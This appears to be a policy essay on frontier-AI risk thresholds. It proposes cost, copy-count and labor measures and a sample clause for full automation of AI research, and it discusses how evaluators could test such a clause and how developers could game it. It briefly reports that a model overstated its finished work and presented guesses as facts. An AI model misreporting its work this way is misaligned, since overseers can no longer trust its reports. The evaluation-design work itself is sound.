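The system costs a twelfth as much as a person by the narrowest accounting and 1.7 times as much by the broadest. It would meet Anthropic's limit of a factor of 5 under both, but it could pass or fail a requirement of roughly equal cost, like Google's, depending on whether the cost of experiments is counted. A rule should list the costs it covers, because a term like "all-inclusive" leaves the company to decide which costs to count.

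METR notes that a total cost is awkward to convert back into hours of human time when much of that cost comes from experiments. This is a good reason to state the limit in money.

The system in the table needs eight hours of human checking for every 40 hours of work it replaces, so it hasn't fully replaced anyone. A rule about full automation should limit how much human help the system may have, as well as count what that help costs.

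Training costs are better left out, because a developer has already paid them by the time it decides how many copies to run, and someone who steals the model never pays them.

### Counting copies

When OpenAI let GPT-6 Astra use up to 64 subagents to break into a browser, an evaluator could have counted one agent or as many as 65. Each subagent has its own context, so by the usual definition each is a copy. But an operator could have a single process work on 65 contexts in turn and call it one copy. A server that processes several hundred contexts in a batch could likewise be counted as one copy or several hundred, since it is one program doing many separate jobs.

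Waiting makes the number of copies even less clear. An agent that has started an overnight experiment needs almost no computing power until the results arrive, so the operator can store its context and use the chips for another agent. If agents spend nine tenths of their time waiting, chips that can run 100 copies at once can serve about 1,000 agents.

Finished work is easier to count than copies. A system that finishes 2,000 jobs a week, each of which would take a person a week, does the work of 2,000 people, however many processes it uses. Counting finished work also fits Google's expectation that faster AI research will come from models built into larger systems and workflows, not from a model alone.

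But total output doesn't measure how much a system can do at once. A system that attacked 1,000 companies in one morning would be much harder to stop than one that attacked them over a year. For threats like this, a rule can add a deadline or a minimum number of jobs running at once, counting each job once even if many processes work on it.

### What a single score hides

Suppose an evaluator multiplies the number of copies by the share of their work that is usable. A thousand copies with 90% usable work and 90,000 copies with 1% usable work would both score 900. But the 1,000 good copies might design a new weapon, while the 90,000 poor ones might be useful only for work that is easy to check. The two groups would also need different safeguards, because a limit on each customer's use of the model would hinder the 90,000 copies but might not stop one good copy from giving somebody a dangerous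 answer.

An index that combined ability with price and number of copies would be even harder to interpret than one that combines only abilities, which already hides differences between them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives it 162.0 on an index of many benchmarks, compared with 160.7 for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Yet Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on CoBench, an internal test of how well models find the causes of real engineering problems. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, found it markedly better than Opus 5 on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun but still below human experts at open-ended research.

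### Three ways to report ability and labor

An evaluator could combine everything into one level, publish two separate labels, or publish a performance curve with no level at all.

| | One combined level | Two labels | A curve with no level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Level 4" | "Week-long engineering jobs for up to 40 chip-hours; labor of 20,000 people for the developer" | A score at every budget |
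| If chip rents halve | The level may rise | Only the labor label changes | Every score becomes cheaper |
| Separates quality from quantity | No | Yes | Only if it also gives the number of copies |
| Shows when a company must act | Yes | Yes, if a rule explains how to use the labels | No |

The ability label would show whether one run could cause harm, and the labor label would show how much work a particular actor could get from the system. An evaluator could recalculate the labor label every few months without running new ability tests, and could give separate figures for a criminal group and a state.

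Research on thresholds supports the general idea of separate labels, but not necessarily these two. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue for using training computation to find models that need a closer look, capabilities to decide when a company needs more safeguards, and risk estimates to help choose the capability thresholds. The 166 experts in Schuett, Choi and colleagues' *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally thought that different thresholds should use different measures, and that some should concern something other than the model.

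A labor label would also fit naturally into company frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a company typically first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, then whether safeguards make the model acceptable to release or train further. In the second step, Google considers the scale of a release, because a small private release may be much less risky than a large public one. An estimate of how much labor the release would supply could inform the same decision.

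Two labels are harder to explain than one level, and a company might emphasize whichever looked safer. The rule would have to specify which labels matter for each threat. A high ability label should be enough by itself for pathogen design, while a modest ability label could be enough for mass fraud when combined with a high labor label.

A curve of success against cost preserves the most information, and readers can check whatever budget concerns them. But if nobody has agreed in advance which point on the curve requires action, a company can always argue that its model hasn't reached a dangerous one. Publishing such a curve for hacking would also help criminals plan their spending, so evaluators might share some curves only with governments and other developers.

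Two labels seem best for general use, with curves as evidence. A combined level can still work for a narrow threat where the actor and the work are known, such as a company automating its own AI research.

### A sample clause

The table sets out a possible clause for that case. A developer would reach the threshold when one of its AI systems could meet every condition, whether or not it had replaced anyone.

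| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Task | The system can do all the team's research and engineering at least as well as the team, with at most one hour of human help for every 40 hours of work it replaces |
| Reference team | The 500 research scientists and engineers the developer employed on January 1, 2026, with the tools they had then |
| Cost multiple | The work costs at most five times what the team would cost |
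| Actor | The developer, running the system itself |
| Compute share | The system uses at most 20% of the computing power the developer owns or rents |
| Copies | At least 120 copies can run at once at human speed, or fewer, faster copies that finish as much work |
| Deadline | The system finishes each project no later than the team would |
| Cost accounting | The AI's cost includes computing at the past year's average rent, tools, experiments, failed attempts and human help. The team's cost includes pay, benefits, tools, computing and experiments. Neither includes training the model |

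The figure of 120 copies comes from the size of the team. Five hundred people working 40 hours a week supply 20,000 hours, and a copy running around the clock supplies 168, so it takes about 119 copies to match the team. Because the date is fixed, the developer can't change the result by hiring or dismissing people.

Suppose the developer spends 44 billion dollars a year on computing, so 20% of its computing power costs about a million dollars an hour. The team costs 300 dollars per hour of work, so the limit for AI is 1,500 dollars. The table applies the clause to three systems that work at human speed. The hourly prices include everything in the cost accounting.

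| | Brilliant system | Middling system | Brilliant system after a twentyfold price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per copy per hour | 20,000 dollars | 1 dollar | 1,000 dollars |
| Copies that can run | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of running all the copies for an hour | 1 million dollars | 1 million dollars | 1 million dollars |
| Can do all the team's work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Price as a multiple of the team's | 67 | 0.003 | 3.3 |
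| Reaches the threshold | No | No | Yes |

All three would cost the same to run at full scale, but only the discounted system reaches the threshold. The brilliant system is far too expensive before the price cut, and its 50 copies could do the work of only 210 people. That result is reasonable for a clause about replacing a research staff. But a rich attacker could buy 100 hours of the brilliant system's work for 2 million dollars, so a developer would also need a threshold for weapons design that ignores price.

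The middling system fails because it can't do some of the work, and extra copies don't change that. But a million copies could still be dangerous if they committed fraud on a huge scale or took over most of the routine work of AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) makes a related objection to relying on a test of full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results, progress could become much faster even if people still chose the direction of the research. The clause therefore needs a separate test for faster progress, like the one in Anthropic's policy.

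Whether the discounted system reaches the threshold depends on why it became cheaper. If better software lets each copy run on a twentieth of the chips, the developer can run 1,000 copies and the system reaches the threshold. If chip rents fall twentyfold, each copy costs 1,000 dollars an hour, but the developer's existing chips can still run only 50 copies, so the system doesn't reach the threshold until the developer gets more chips. If the developer just charges customers less, nothing changes, because the clause uses chip rents, not the developer's prices.

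The result also depends on the team's wage. If the team cost 150 dollars an hour, METR's figure for skilled labor, the limit would be 750 dollars. The discounted system would fail because it would cost 6.7 times as much as the team.

### How much warning a cost multiple gives

A cost multiple above 1 gives advance warning, because the threshold applies before AI becomes as cheap as people. The earlier formula for how long a price takes to become affordable also gives the length of this warning. With a multiple of 5 and a price that falls tenfold a year, the warning is 12 × ln(5) / ln(10), or about 8.4 months.

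| Cost multiple | Price falls 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 5 | 17.6 months | 8.4 months | 5.7 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 12 months | 8.1 months |
| 50 | 43 months | 20 months | 13.8 months |

The company loses some of this time before it notices that it has reached the threshold. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models, every three to six months. If a company checked costs only every six months, it could have 2.4 of the 8.4 months left. To guarantee a full year to prepare after a six-month delay, it would need 18 months of warning, which requires a multiple of about 32 if costs fall tenfold each year.

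Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, so it would often notice sooner. With a delay of one month, a multiple of about 12 would still leave a year. But a cheaper way of running an old model might not lead to a new analysis, because it doesn't make the model more capable. A clause with a cost limit should therefore also require a new assessment when running costs fall a lot.

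Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may adjust these thresholds or test more often if progress is too fast for its safety buffer. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped it in 2024 because it didn't think the science of evaluation was mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It is also hard to choose a cost multiple, because nobody knows how fast prices will fall.

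A multiple also gives no warning if the first system able to do the work is already cheap, as the Astra models were in AISI's hacking test. In that case, only tests of ability can give warning, such as checking how many of the team's jobs the best current model can finish.

### How an evaluator could test the clause

An evaluator could draw 200 jobs at random from the team's records, including long projects and ones that failed. The system would attempt each job with the files and messages the team had when it started, and reviewers would compare the results without knowing which were the AI's. The evaluator would record every cost and stop an attempt when its total cost reached five times what the team had spent on that job.

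This would be expensive. A week-long job costs the team $12,000, so the AI could spend up to $60,000 on it, and 200 such jobs could cost $12 million. The evaluator could start with 20 jobs and stop if the system clearly failed several that the team had completed. Passing all 200 would still leave some doubt, because a system that fails 1.5% of jobs has about a 5% chance of passing them all.

The evaluator would also have to run 120 copies together for several weeks, because a test of one copy wouldn't show whether the copies slowed one another down, repeated the same experiments or overwrote one another's work.

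Anthropic's own assessment is much less formal. Its system card for Mythos 5.1 relies mainly on its staff's experience of using the model in their daily work. They didn't find it close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers. They saw it state guesses as facts, exaggerate how much it had finished and repeat actions that weren't working. Anthropic no longer uses many of its older automated tests of AI research for this decision, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on them.

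CoBench is closer to the test the clause requires. It gives a model a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

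But finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's work, and the 85% mark doesn't include cost. Anthropic could include it by reporting how much it costs for a model to reach each score. The budget may already affect the results, since Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have scored below Opus 5 partly because it ran shorter investigations with the same token budget.

Anthropic's system card concludes that Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold without comparing costs. That comparison is unnecessary while the model clearly can't do the work, but the factor of 5 will matter once a model can.

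Surveys of staff are a weak substitute for this kind of test. For its February 2026 report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the chance could still have been substantial. Five people initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic then questioned only those five. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May, and in one it said it expected corrections to Anthropic's report.

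METR recommends that Anthropic also track spending on the inputs to AI research, which would help an outside evaluator check the part of the clause about cost. METR's own test of Mythos 5.1 lasted ten business days and wasn't meant to verify whether the model had reached any of Anthropic's thresholds.

### How a developer could game it

To stay below the threshold, a developer could make its system look expensive by letting the agent run wasteful experiments during the test, or by waiting until after the test to make the model more efficient. An evaluator would find it hard to prove intent, because METR's NanoGPT agents spent most of their money on experiments without anyone trying to inflate the cost. The clause could instead require the developer to use the cheapest method it knows, and let the evaluator compare the test with records of how staff use the system. If staff routinely got the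 same work done for a tenth of the price, the evaluator would use the lower price.

The developer could also understate the human team's cost, for example by leaving out bonuses and company shares. If this cut the team's apparent cost from 300 to 150 dollars an hour, the discounted system in the example would no longer reach the threshold. An auditor could prevent this by taking the figures from the company's accounts.

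A developer could also add unnecessary human steps, such as having an employee approve every experiment, and then claim that the system needs too much human help to meet the task condition. The evaluator should remove such steps and see whether the results get worse. The developer could also move chips to a partner company to reduce the computing power it appears to control, so the clause should cover any chips it can use under contract.

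Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on risk can encourage companies to make artificially low risk estimates. A cost limit would similarly encourage high cost estimates. Participants in Schuett and colleagues' survey also worried that companies might understate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They generally wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. For this clause, that would mean letting someone outside the company choose the jobs, run the test and see the accounts.

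A company can avoid a threshold most easily by changing it. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to revise or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks the bar for doing this should be much higher, especially when a model is about to cross. Some revisions will be necessary, since Anthropic says its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". A clause with eight conditions has more parts to revise than a simple one. A regulator could allow changes only after public notice and apply the old wording to any model already in training.
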